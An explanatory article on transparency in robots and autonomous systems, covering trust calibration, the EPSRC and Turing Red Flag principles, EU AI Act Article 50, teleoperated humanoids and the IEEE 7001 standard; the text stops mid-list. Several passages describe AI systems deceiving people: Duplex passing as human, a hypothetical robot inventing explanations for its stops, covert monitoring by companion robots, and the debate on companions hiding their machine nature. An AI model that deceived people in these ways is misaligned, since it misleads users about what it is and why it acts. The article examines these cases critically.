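# Explaining robot behaviour to users: reliability, unexpected behaviour and decisions

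## What robot transparency means

Robot transparency means giving people honest information about the causes of a robot's behaviour, in a form they can understand. It is part of the study of autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that make their own decisions in response to their inputs, with varying degrees of human involvement. Engineers, psychologists and ethicists who write about transparency do not all use the term in the same sense.

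People may need different explanations of the same robot behaviour. Suppose a robot carrying medicines from a pharmacy to a ward stops halfway along a corridor, with nothing obvious in front of it. A nurse waiting for the medicines has to decide whether to fetch them. A visitor coming the other way cannot tell whether the robot is letting people pass or has broken down. An engineer wants to know which sensor reading, or which step in the robot's plan, made it stop. All three want to know why the robot stopped, but an answer that satisfies the engineer would be close to useless to the visitor.

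Something very similar happened in the basement of a Danish hospital, where mobile robots had hauled carts of cutlery since 2016. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, interviewed 26 employees and watched the robots at work. The robots stopped whenever their sensors detected a person or object too close. Staff did not realise this was why, and the stops exasperated them. A tablet showed the kitchen staff where each robot was but not what it was doing, so when one stood still they could not tell whether it had a technical fault, a colleague had left a box in its way, or someone had sabotaged it. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

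### Mental models and trust

Everyone in the corridor has a mental model of the robot, an idea of how it behaves that they use to predict what it will do. The nurse's may be no more than "it stops for people and then carries on", while the engineer's includes sensors and a route planner. The visitor has never seen the robot before and can only guess from experience of people and trolleys, which can be misleading. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots in a large European airport. One robot stopped directly in the path of a couple and of a mother with a child. After a few seconds the passengers decided to walk round it, but the robot set off again across the mother's new path, and she had to pull the child along to get clear. Bystanders cannot tell whether a stopped robot is yielding or stuck, which researchers call the halting problem.

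The nurse's difficulty is more a matter of trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. A nurse may trust the robot and still carry the medicines by hand because summoning it takes too long.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in a given situation. Suppose the robot arrives on time in 95 runs out of 100 at night but only 60 during visiting hours. A nurse who counts on it at all hours overtrusts it during visiting hours, and a nurse who never uses it undertrusts it at night (Lee and See call this "distrust"). Lee and See add that trust can vary in how specific it is to a function or a moment. A nurse who thinks the robot is on time nearly four times in five is about right on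 average, but underestimates it at night and overestimates it during visiting hours.

Trusting a machine too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also mention paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, imagine both errors with a robot that helps care for elderly people. A patient who fears the robot may refuse it and miss prescribed treatment, or a patient may keep using it without noticing that it has malfunctioned.

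Low trust is not always undertrust, though. In the Danish basement, eight of the 16 kitchen staff did the robots' jobs themselves because they felt they could not rely on them. Nurses at a hospital near Seattle told reporters for Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?* that they would not send blood samples with Moxi, a delivery robot, because it got lost between floors and the blood might reach the lab too late to be usable. If Moxi did get lost often enough to justify this, their low trust was well calibrated. Calling it undertrust would require knowing how often the robot succeeded at that task in that building. The manufacturer reports more than 1.3 million completed tasks across all its hospitals, but without a count of failures, that total doesn't show how reliable the robot is. Transparency should therefore not aim simply to raise trust, since an honest display of a poor record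 ought to lower it.

### The EPSRC principle

The best-known early statement of transparency in robot ethics comes from Britain. In September 2010, engineers, lawyers, social scientists and artists met at a retreat organised by two public funding bodies, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). They drafted five principles for people who design, sell and use robots, and published them online in 2011. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues give the fourth principle, which is that robots are manufactured artefacts, that designers should not make them "in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users", and that "their machine nature should be transparent".

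The drafters had companions and toys in mind. An owner might grow attached to a robot pet, and the manufacturer could then claim that the pet has needs that cost money. *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) gives the example of someone who hires a house sitter to keep a robot from being lonely. The rule allows some illusions. Boden and colleagues thought it acceptable, sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence, provided that anyone who owns or meets it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it really is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. *The Hospital Robots among Us* (Nusbaum, 2023) reports that Moxi's digital eyes turn from blue circles into pink hearts after it gets through a door. The rule seems to permit this as long as a patient who wonders about the hearts can learn that they are an effect on a screen.

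Some roboticists object that their robots work only by deceiving people, since a companion robot cannot relieve loneliness in someone who sees it as an appliance. Bryson treats this as an unproven empirical claim. People become deeply involved with characters they know are fictional, so emotional engagement probably does not depend on deception. If experiments showed that it did, the advantages and disadvantages of deceiving people would have to be weighed.

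How a designer should comply is much less clear. The drafters wrote that this was the hardest of the five rules to express clearly. They asked, but did not settle, whether every robot should carry a visible bar-code or something similar, and whether an owner should always be able to look up the robot's functions in a register.

A manual might satisfy the principle as worded. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could comply by putting technical documentation on a website, which the user would then have to find, read and understand. In an earlier version of their paper, *Why is my robot behaving like that?* (2016), they name elderly and non-specialist users as people who may struggle with the technical terms in such manuals. A manual can list the conditions under which the robot stops, such as an obstacle at close range or the loss of its position on the map, but the nurse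 in the corridor cannot learn from it which one has occurred this time, and the visitor does not have a manual at all.

### Four readings and a definition

In 2017, Theodorou and colleagues set out four meanings of "transparency", one of which is the absence of deception. A robot transparent in this sense lets the visitor find out that it is a machine for delivering medicines, but the visitor still learns nothing about the stop.

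Transparency can also mean reporting reliability, or how prone the system is to error in a given context. Theodorou and colleagues trace this definition to a 2003 study by Dzindolet and others, in which participants given feedback about a system's failures became better at judging when to rely on it. The nurse in the corridor would learn that three in five deliveries arrive on time at this hour, and might well go and fetch the medicines.

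Other researchers have taken transparency to mean reporting unexpected behaviour, with the robot sending an alert when it detects something abnormal. Theodorou and colleagues worry that this may replace one black box with another, because nothing guarantees that a robot will detect its own misbehaviour. They grant that detecting a problem is often easier than diagnosing it. A robot that keeps a model of its surroundings can detect that its sensor readings do not fit the model, even if it has no record of the cause. Alerts also leave out normal behaviour that puzzles people. If the delivery robot stopped because its program makes it stop near people, it detects nothing abnormal and sends no alert, even if the nurse and the visitor are confused. Nusbaum describes patients and visitors looking on "slightly confused" as Moxi paused to badge open an automatic door, a normal part of its job.

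Cases like that one are the reason for the fourth reading, on which transparency exposes the robot's decision making in general. Reliability reports and alerts, Theodorou and colleagues argue, deal only with exceptional circumstances. Their own definition is wider. A robot is transparent to inspection if the user can, on request, obtain accurate information about

- its capabilities,
- its goals and its progress towards them,
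- its sensory inputs,
- its reliability, and
- any unexpected events.

People must also be able to understand the information, which means leaving out some detail, because a robot may make decisions far faster than a person can follow them.

The definition lists both reliability and unexpected events, so it includes the two narrower aims. It also covers the robot's ordinary operation. Someone who queried the robot in the corridor might learn that it is going to the ward and has 60 metres left, that a sensor registers an object 40 centimetres away on the left, and that no unexpected event has occurred. The nurse can then decide to wait briefly, and the visitor can move a bag. If there is nothing on the left, the engineer knows which sensor to check.

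Theodorou and colleagues present all this as what the EPSRC principle requires, which seems to stretch the principle. The drafters' commentary is about what a robot is and what it is for, so a clear label on the casing could satisfy the principle even if the robot never explained why it stopped. The 2017 definition is better read as an extension of the principle by a group that included one of its drafters, and it needs its own justification. The group says that its beliefs need further testing, although it could already cite an experiment with a small robot, R5, in which a live display of the robot's decisions gave observers a more accurate mental model of it.

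The words "on request" also limit the definition, because people ask when they suspect that something is wrong. A nurse who overtrusts the robot and assumes that the medicines are on their way has no reason to pick up the tablet. An alert would reach that nurse, so in this respect the wider definition is weaker than the narrow aim it absorbs, unless the robot also provides some of what it records without being asked. Bystanders need somewhere to ask, too. In the field study *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), passers-by could look through a peephole in a stuck street robot and read on a screen what it was uncertain about. They helped the robot on 29 occasions, and on 27 of these they had looked in and read the screen first. This is good evidence that helpers used the information, but it does not show what share of all passers-by would stop to look, since the 29 occasions cover only people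 who helped. The definition also does not specify who should get which items. The engineering body IEEE has since addressed this by setting separate levels of transparency for different groups.

### Explainability, predictability and legibility

Researchers often use related terms, such as legibility and explainability, interchangeably with transparency or with one another. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, surveyed research on robot planning and found that the terms overlap and sometimes conflict. In that research, a "transparent" plan is usually one whose early steps reveal the robot's goal, which other researchers call a legible plan. The review *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020) describes legibility and explainability as similar. However, a robot can have any one of these properties without the others.

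Predictability and legibility are the easiest to define exactly, thanks to Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. An observer who knows the goal and can foresee the movement is watching predictable motion. An observer who sees the movement and can infer the goal is watching legible motion. The inferences run in opposite directions. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) puts both as probabilities, which in simplified form are:

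- legibility: P(actual goal | path so far)
- predictability: P(rest of the path | path so far, observer's model of the robot)

Suppose the corridor ends in two doors, the ward on the left and the laboratory on the right. People who know that the robot is going to the ward expect it to head straight for the left-hand door. For the first few metres, that path is almost the same as the path to the laboratory, so an onlooker who doesn't know the destination might put the odds at 50:50. If the robot swings out to the left-hand wall at once, the odds may shift to 90:10 in favour of the ward, but nobody would have foreseen the detour. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict in this way. The wide swing provides only legibility, because the onlooker learns where the robot is going but is surprised by the route and gets neither reasons for it nor access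 to the robot's workings.

A robot that pauses for twenty seconds at the same fire door on every run is an example of predictability alone. The staff soon learn to expect the pause, but they don't know why it happens and have nothing they can consult to find out. The pause also doesn't reveal the robot's goal, because it happens whatever the destination. Predictability is still useful. According to *But where are you going*, a paper on mobile robots that share space with people, earlier studies found that people preferred more predictable robots and performed better when working near them. But a correct prediction is weak evidence of understanding. In the experiments reported in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's real objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy on average, but 8% of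 participants reached 80% or more with a model that matched it poorly or not at all.

Predictable behaviour can still differ from what people expected at the outset. Chakraborti and colleagues use the term "explicability" for how closely a plan matches an observer's expectations. In their example, a robot takes the long way round because its protruding arm might hit a wall. The route looks senseless to an observer who does not know about the arm, but it is predictable after the first step because there is then only one way to complete it.

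Explainability is the capacity to say why the system did something. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that patrols a rehabilitation unit and sends alerts to the staff's phones, with an optional interface for obtaining explanations. Suppose the delivery robot had such an interface, but a separate program with no access to the route planner wrote the answers. It might produce "I stopped to let a patient pass" whether or not there was a patient. The staff would have a plausible explanation, but the robot would not be transparent. Its movements could also remain erratic and hard to read.

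Transparency without predictability, legibility or explainability is the hardest case to construct. One example is a robot standing still at a junction while its tablet correctly shows everything on the 2017 list, including that the planner is about to pick at random between two equally short routes. Nobody can predict which way the robot will turn, and it isn't moving, so its motion gives no clue to its destination. It also cannot answer questions such as "why didn't you take the lift?", so the nurse would have to work out the answer from the goal and the sensor readings. Transparency and explainability are hard to separate here, because a robot that reports its goals and inputs in plain terms has already supplied most of what an explanation needs.

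## Saying what the system is and what it is for

Before people ask why a robot stopped, they may need to know what it is. The robot, or the people who deploy it, can tell them four things:

- that it is a machine,
- how far it acts without a person controlling it,
- what its makers built it to do, and
- who operates it, meaning the person or organisation that answers for it.

A system can convey one of these truthfully and clearly without conveying another. Google's Duplex system telephoned businesses to make reservations, so whoever answered knew the purpose of the call. But Duplex imitated the tics of human speech and, according to *Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020), gave people the impression that a human was calling. A visitor can see that a hospital delivery robot is a machine, but may not know whether it carries medicines, cleans the floor or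 films the corridor. A company logo on the side would identify the robot's operator but not its purpose.

Sometimes people know what a system does but not whether it does it autonomously. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) recalls a friend asking how a self-service checkout recognised fruit and vegetables. Walsh, an AI researcher, suggested that an algorithm classified them by colour and shape. The friend then pointed to a CCTV display behind them, where a human operator was classifying the items.

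The same robot, used for the same purpose, can be acceptable to people from one operator and not from another. In *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025), 22 people at three workshops in Cambridge discussed robots that lead wellbeing exercises, knowing that they were robots and what they were for. Participants in a group of four humanities researchers said they would not use one if their employer had access to the data, because they would feel watched and worry about having to "perform a type of wellness" at work. They thought it might be different if a healthcare provider owned the robot. A group of four is too small to show how common this view is.

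A statement of purpose may also be true but incomplete. *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes robots that might keep patients company while covertly monitoring their wellbeing. Calling such a robot a "companion" is accurate, but it leaves out the monitoring, which is the function a patient is most likely to refuse.

### Lyons's six models

*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) proposed a fuller list of what a robot should convey to the people who work with it. Lyons, a psychologist at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, thought earlier researchers had defined transparency too narrowly, as explaining odd behaviour or reporting reliability. The list has six parts, which Lyons calls models. Four cover what the robot should convey about itself and its situation, and two cover what it should show it knows about the people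 it works with.

| Model | What it covers | What the corridor robot might convey |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Why the robot exists and the general rules it acts by | It carries supplies between departments and gives way to people |
| Task | Its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors | It is taking medicines to the ward and has 60 metres left |
| Analytical | How it reaches decisions | It stops when a sensor registers anything close by, and cannot tell a person from a bag |
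| Environment | Conditions around it, and their effect on its performance | The corridor is crowded, so it will be slow |
| Teamwork | Who does what, and the robot's current level of autonomy | It is driving itself, and a nurse must unload it |
| Human state | The workload, emotions and physical condition of the people it works with | The nurse has called it three times and may be under pressure |

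The intentional and task models are easy to confuse. Lyons separates them with the example of a flying search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but suggests a fault if it should be returning to base. To judge which is happening, the operator needs to know what stage of the task the robot has reached, as well as that it is for search and rescue.

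The intentional model also includes how the robot will treat people. Lyons suggests that if a robot can override a human order, its users should know beforehand when and why it might do so. A nurse would want to know, for example, whether the delivery robot will leave with an urgent blood sample after being told to wait.

The analytical model also has a practical use. Suppose a robot chooses where to search by combining satellite images with ground sensor readings. An operator who knows this and learns that someone has compromised the ground sensors can take over more of the steering.

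Lyons expects people to learn much of this in training, especially the intentional and analytical models, and to get the rest from displays, but warns that too much information may confuse them. That suits an Air Force crew, but the visitor in the corridor has had no training, so any information the visitor needs has to be on the robot or near it. The robot's shape can help show its function, as in Lyons's example of a cleaning robot that looks like a maid. Lyons notes that an automated system inside a car has no appearance of its own to do this.

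Lyons's six models cover only two of the four statements at the start of this section. The intentional model includes the robot's purpose, and the teamwork model includes its autonomy. None of the models includes the fact that the robot is a machine or who operates it, presumably because a military team already knows both. Members of the public may not know either. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment showing that people who receive all six kinds of information do better than people who receive two or three.

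### The Turing Red Flag and Article 50

Walsh proposed a Turing Red Flag law, whose name refers to a British act of 1865 that required a person to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. Under the proposal, designers should make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. Walsh compares the design requirement to a Californian law of 2004 under which toy guns on public display must be transparent or brightly coloured, so that police officers do not mistake them for real ones.

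Labelling a system as autonomous is honest, and it also helps people predict what the system will do. Walsh suggests that self-driving cars could carry special number plates, as learner drivers do, or flash a magenta light whenever they are driving themselves. Other drivers could then expect the car to stop when the lights change, and to slow down at a diversion while it works out where the road now goes. The label improves their mental model of the car if self-driving cars do behave in these ways.

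Walsh expected some people to call the proposal premature, and replied that a new technology is most dangerous while society is still adjusting to it. Once AI was commonplace, society might repeal the law, as Britain did with the red flag in 1896.

The European Union has since written a similar duty into law. Article 50(1) of its AI Act applies to providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people are informed they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some law-enforcement systems.

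The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. That summer, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but it did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page marks only the seventh paragraph, on codes of practice for labelling AI-generated content, as amended. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions only one grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026 and covered only the machine-readable marking of content by systems already on the market. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

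The law covers robots. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) list humanoid robots and robotic pets among the systems that must disclose what they are, and leave out industrial robots that work in closed settings away from people. The Commission approved the wording in July 2026. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The page for its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, has the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

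It is less clear whether the duty covers the corridor robot. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, which may be physical. A robot that answers questions or asks people to move would qualify, while one that only brakes for them is a borderline case. If it does qualify, its maker might argue that it is obviously a robot, and under the guidelines visible mechanical parts support that argument. But the guidelines allow the exception for obvious cases only where there is "almost no doubt", and rule it out where the public using a system includes children, elderly people or people with cognitive disabilities to whom its nature is less obvious. Hospitals have many such people, so a notice on the robot would be the safer choice. A notice only in the manual or the terms and conditions would not be enough, which closes the loophole that Theodorou and colleagues saw in the EPSRC principle.

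In its guidelines, the European Commission also argues that disclosure remains necessary as AI spreads, because people may know that AI systems exist and still not recognise one when they meet it.

Article 50 also affects Lyons's human-state model, because it requires an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it. A hospital whose robot inferred frustration from visitors' faces would have to tell the visitors. It could not normally use the robot to infer frustration from its nurses' faces, because the Act prohibits emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons.

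Article 50(1) is narrower than the four statements. It requires providers to disclose that a system is AI, but not what it is for or how much of its behaviour a person controls. It also doesn't require them to disclose on whose behalf the system acts, though the guidelines advise this for software agents.

### When a person is at the controls

Visible motors and joints show that something is a machine, but not whether software or a person is controlling it. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled at least some of the robots' actions. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* mentions another apparent case of remote control (teleoperation) at a technology expo in 2025. Guests who thought the robots were producing the conversation without human help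 would have overestimated the robots' abilities. They might then place too much trust in a similar robot working without an operator.

Remote control matters more in a private home. In October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X opened pre-orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. DroneXL (2025) reported that when the *Wall Street Journal* tested it, every task needed a remote operator, who watched through the robot's cameras. According to 1X's website, as quoted by The NESS (2025), "NEO works autonomously by default" and owners could schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through any chore it did not know.

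Both accounts could be true. A robot can be autonomous by default and still need a person for every chore its owner wants done, if it has not yet learned any of them. Readers can't tell from the company's sentence how often that happens. In a Polish article from July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected NEO to reach American homes in late 2026 and to be controlled by operators at first. By 25 October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described it as already on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026).

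1X has built in some safeguards. BGR reports that operators take control only at the owner's request, the owner can end a session at any time from an app, and the robot's ears light up blue while an operator is in control. Owners can also keep NEO out of parts of the home and may be able to have people blurred in the operator's view, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. However, Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let company employees see into their homes and control the robot, officially to collect data for training it. Owners should therefore know that NEO's purpose is to collect training data as well as to do housework.

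Before buying, a householder needs to know:

- which chores the robot currently does by itself,
- who employs the operators and what they can see and hear,
- whether the company keeps the recordings and trains its AI on them, and
- how to tell that a session has started and how to stop it.

A guest is in a weaker position, having signed no contract and installed no app. Blue ears are a useful signal to an owner who has learned what they mean, but a guest could easily mistake them for decoration, like the pink hearts in Moxi's eyes. Guests need to hear in plain words that a person elsewhere can see the room through the robot, and which company that person works for. The householder could explain this at the door but may forget, so the robot should also announce it when a session begins. Guests need to know early enough to leave the room or ask the householder to end the session. They do not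 need the operator's name. The Robot Report, a trade publication, argues that 1X would have to be open about when its robots are under remote control but should also protect operators' anonymity.

Neither Walsh's rule nor Article 50(1) clearly requires any of this. Both are meant to stop people from mistaking a machine for a human. With a teleoperated robot, the guest makes the opposite mistake and believes that only a machine is present. The Commission's guidelines do not require an AI notice for replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent, so an operator speaking through NEO would probably not need one. Under Walsh's rule, an unlit magenta lamp would imply that a person was driving, but only to people who knew the convention. EU consumer law requires traders to describe a product's main characteristics before a sale, which helps the buyer but not the guest. Data protection law also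 applies and may do more for guests, since the cameras film them.

Publicity does little to prepare people. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from the small independent website Token Runner, checked ten videos by humanoid makers in October 2026. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, and one had partial labels. Five had no statement either way, and Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. None indicated when a person was steering. Without a label, viewers cannot tell whether a robot was under remote control.

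### Showing ownership and purpose in public

Passers-by know even less than guests, since there may be no householder to ask. *FIT Guidelines*, Høystad's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, offers eight guidelines for mobile robots in public spaces, four on ownership and four on purpose. They concern people who are near the robot but not using it.

On ownership, Høystad compares robots to scaffolding on a pavement, which carries a company name and a telephone number. A robot should show a name that people can read from several angles, because a logo alone may mean nothing to them. It should also give people a way to reach someone who actually controls it. They will expect somebody to answer whenever the robot is out, even at 11 at night. Høystad also recommends number plates or certification marks, as long as they are genuine.

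A number plate is useful only if someone keeps a register. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) had already proposed a register, modelled on vehicle registration, in which every autonomous robot would have a legal custodian. This would put into practice another EPSRC principle, that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

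To make a robot's purpose clear, Høystad recommends combining a shape that suggests its job with icons and short labels, so that people can work out what it does from a distance. A display can show whether the robot is driving itself or under remote control, and where it is heading. The display should not be too specific. People accept a robot showing that it is going to a café, but not to a particular home address. In the hospital, "ward supplies" would be enough for a visitor, while a patient's name or prescription would reveal too much. How much further detail a person needs depends on the type of robot, its purpose and the person's role.

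Høystad tested the guidelines by showing 62 people AI-generated images of robots that did or did not follow them. Robots that followed the guidelines scored significantly higher for acceptance, and the recommended cues made their purpose and ownership clearer. This is some evidence that disclosure need not put people off, although the participants rated pictures rather than encountering a robot on a pavement.

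Acceptance is also a doubtful measure of transparency. One guideline recommends visible hatches and charging ports because signs of human involvement put people at ease. Høystad forbids fake ones, such as a decorative hatch that does not open. But even a genuine hatch shows only that someone sometimes services the robot. If passers-by conclude that a person is watching over it now, they will feel calmer because of a false belief. A better test would be to ask passers-by who was controlling the robot and whom they would call if it blocked a wheelchair ramp, and check their answers.

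### Would a companion robot help more if it hid its machine nature?

So far, more disclosure has seemed better as long as it respects privacy and stays readable, but companion robots may be an exception. Bryson doubted that such robots must deceive people to comfort them. Wortham and colleagues explain why deception might be necessary, although they hope to show that it is not. People feel companionship with a robot partly because they attribute a mind to it, with its own beliefs and wishes. If they understand how it works, it may seem less intelligent, so they attribute less of a mind to it and benefit less.

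Wortham and colleagues' second argument is that a friend has interests of their own and chooses to spend time with us, which suggests that the friend values us. A robot that openly exists only to keep people company has made no such choice, so they suggest that being truly transparent about this purpose might disqualify it from being a worthy companion. Walsh also concedes that robots pretending to be human might make better carers and companions for the elderly.

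Wortham and colleagues offer a counterexample themselves. People know that a television has no mind, yet having one on can feel like company. Viewers may knowingly suspend disbelief, or they may respond unconsciously to voices and faces regardless of what they know. Either explanation would allow a robot to be both honest and comforting. Bryson's comparison with fictional characters also suggests that this is possible.

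The 2016 paper reports no experiment, only plans for some. The research that Axelsson and colleagues review gives the worry limited support. Prospective users of robotic wellbeing coaches named the lack of judgement as an advantage over human coaches, so being a machine was part of the robot's appeal. In a 2024 study by Sayis and Gunes, people told a wellbeing robot more about themselves than they told a smart speaker, and only the robot improved their mood. The robot was openly a machine, so a robot can do some good without hiding what it is. But the study did not compare it with a robot whose machine nature was hidden, so it cannot show whether being open about this has drawbacks. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same companion for several weeks, explain its nature fully to only one group, and then compare the groups' loneliness and beliefs about the companion.

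Even if that experiment found a drawback, it would not settle whether deception was acceptable. The EPSRC drafters were concerned about people spending money on a robot's imaginary needs. A lonely person who believes that a robot cares about them may also confide things they would not tell its manufacturer. They cannot weigh those risks against the comfort unless they know what the robot is. Axelsson and colleagues cite earlier advice to tell users that a wellbeing robot has no real emotions, to reduce the risk of over-attachment. The European Commission also asks for more disclosure from companions than from most systems. One clear notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people may become emotionally attached or dependent.

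The worry that disclosure will reduce a companion robot's benefit is more plausible for a live display of its planning program during a conversation than for a single statement that it is a machine. A companion can disclose that it is a machine and who receives its data, and show its inner workings only to people who ask. Covert monitoring is harder to defend. A patient who learned of it might well reject the robot and lose its company, but patients are entitled to make that decision about their privacy.

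Dementia is the most difficult case. Walsh mentions Paro, a furry robot seal used in therapy, which some patients may take for a real animal. A patient who is told that Paro is a robot may forget within minutes, and each correction could cause distress. Telling a relative or carer helps them protect the patient from exploitation, but the patient may still believe that the seal is alive.

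## What different users need to know

A carer and a patient with dementia need different information about the same robot seal, and so do the various people around the delivery robot in the hospital corridor. Theodorou and colleagues use the term "level of abstraction" for the amount of detail in an explanation. A high-level display might show only a progress bar for the delivery, while a low-level one would show each action as the robot takes it and the sensor reading that triggered it. Showing every detail to everyone would overload most people and could make the display unusable.

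### Three factors that set the level of detail

Theodorou and colleagues suggest that the right level depends on at least three factors:

- The user. Developers need low-level detail, while most other people prefer an overview.
- The type of robotic system. A single robot produces a manageable amount of information, but a group of robots sharing a goal produces far more, so its display has to summarise.
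- The purpose of the system. A military robot can do great harm and usually has a trained operator, so it should display and record as much as possible. A robot receptionist mostly meets people who would like a simple account.

Lyons's six models list kinds of information, and these factors help decide how much of each kind to give. Suppose the delivery robot is one of ten in the hospital and has stopped for a bag 40 centimetres from its left side, with 60 metres still to go. Four people could each receive a different message about the stop.

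| Person | Message |
|---|---|
| Nurse | Medicines 60 metres away. Robot waiting for an obstacle to clear. At this hour, 3 deliveries in 5 arrive on time. |
| Visitor | Delivery robot. Stopped because something is close to this side. Will move off when the space is clear. |
| Engineer | Left range sensor 0.40 m, stopping distance 0.50 m. Position on map confirmed. Route planner on hold for 90 seconds. No fault detected. |
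| Fleet supervisor | Ten robots: eight moving, one charging, one stopped for 90 seconds in the ward corridor. No faults detected. |

The visitor's message includes what the robot will do next, which the airport passengers had no way of knowing. The engineer needs the stopping distance as well as the reading, because a reading of 40 centimetres means little to someone who doesn't know that the robot stops at 50.

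The message a supervisor needs depends on the type of system. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that a high-level overview could combine all the robots and show averages. But an average can hide a robot that needs attention. If nine robots make 95% of their deliveries on time and the tenth makes 15%, the average is 87%, which looks like a slight problem with the whole fleet. A count and a list of exceptions would be more useful to a supervisor.

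What a user needs to know can change with the purpose of each trip. A nurse probably does not need to hear about a 90-second stop if the robot is carrying cutlery, but if it is carrying blood for a transfusion, the nurse needs an immediate alert and someone to call.

Theodorou and colleagues offer the three factors as a hypothesis and did not compare different levels of detail in an experiment. They also suggest that the level a person needs depends on demographic background, yet they concluded from their own work with the small robot R5 that a live display of its plan helped people whatever their background. A person's task seems a better guide than age or education. For example, a nurse with an engineering degree still has to decide whether to fetch the medicines. Theodorou and colleagues recommend letting people change the preset level, so this nurse could look at the sensor readings later.

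### What non-technical users can learn

Theodorou and colleagues cite a field study of office workers to show that users differ. They summarise it as finding that people without a technical background neither understand nor retain information from technical inputs such as sensors, but the study's own findings are more encouraging.

In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Software estimated whether each manager was free to talk, using keyboard and mouse activity, events on the computer's desktop, nearby wireless access points and sound. Each screen showed the estimate as a colour between red and green. Some of the managers' staff saw only the colour, while others also saw up to three of the readings that had most influenced the estimate, in phrases such as "talking detected". Over six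 weeks the researchers interviewed eight of the staff, none of whom knew any programming, and compared their mental models of the system with how it worked.

Before the study, staff had judged whether a manager was free mainly from the office door and the voices inside. The system could not detect whether the door was open or who was talking. By the end, staff had given up most of their misconceptions about what it sensed. But their broader ideas about how it estimated availability hardly changed, even when those ideas were wrong and staff had seen evidence against them. Several also described simple forms of machine learning in their own words.

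These users learned about sensors, and some grasped the general principle of the system, but they had more trouble giving up a wrong theory. Tullio and colleagues suggest that users may need feedback about the overall process to correct such a theory, and that displaying only the inputs may not speed up learning, even about the inputs. A nurse who is convinced that the delivery robot stops because it is lost could read "left sensor 0.40 m" every day and still believe it, whereas the message "stops for anything within half a metre" directly contradicts that belief.

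Eight people in one department are too few to show what non-technical users in general can learn. Other evidence suggests that teaching helps. Kulesza, Stumpf, Burnett and Kwan taught people how a music recommender was structured, and those people quickly built sound mental models of its reasoning. The office workers may have kept some of their wrong theories because nobody had explained the right one.

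### The IEEE standard

The three factors help a designer choose a level of detail, but not check the result. IEEE's *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), usually known as IEEE 7001-2021, is meant to make that check possible. IEEE says the standard's purpose is to set out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" for autonomous systems, which include chatbots as well as robots.

The standard defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder, meaning someone with an interest in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and presented "at a level of abstraction and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper describing the draft standard, explains that the definition mentions designers because they share responsibility for providing information.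 A manual can therefore count towards transparency even if the robot itself cannot explain anything.

Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, had sketched five groups of stakeholders in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), pointing out that an elderly person does not need to understand a care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it. The standard uses the same five:

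- end users, such as the nurse, who need to know what the robot is doing and why;
- the public and bystanders, such as the visitor, who need to recognise it as an autonomous system and know what data it collects;
- safety certifiers, who need to see how its makers checked that it works;
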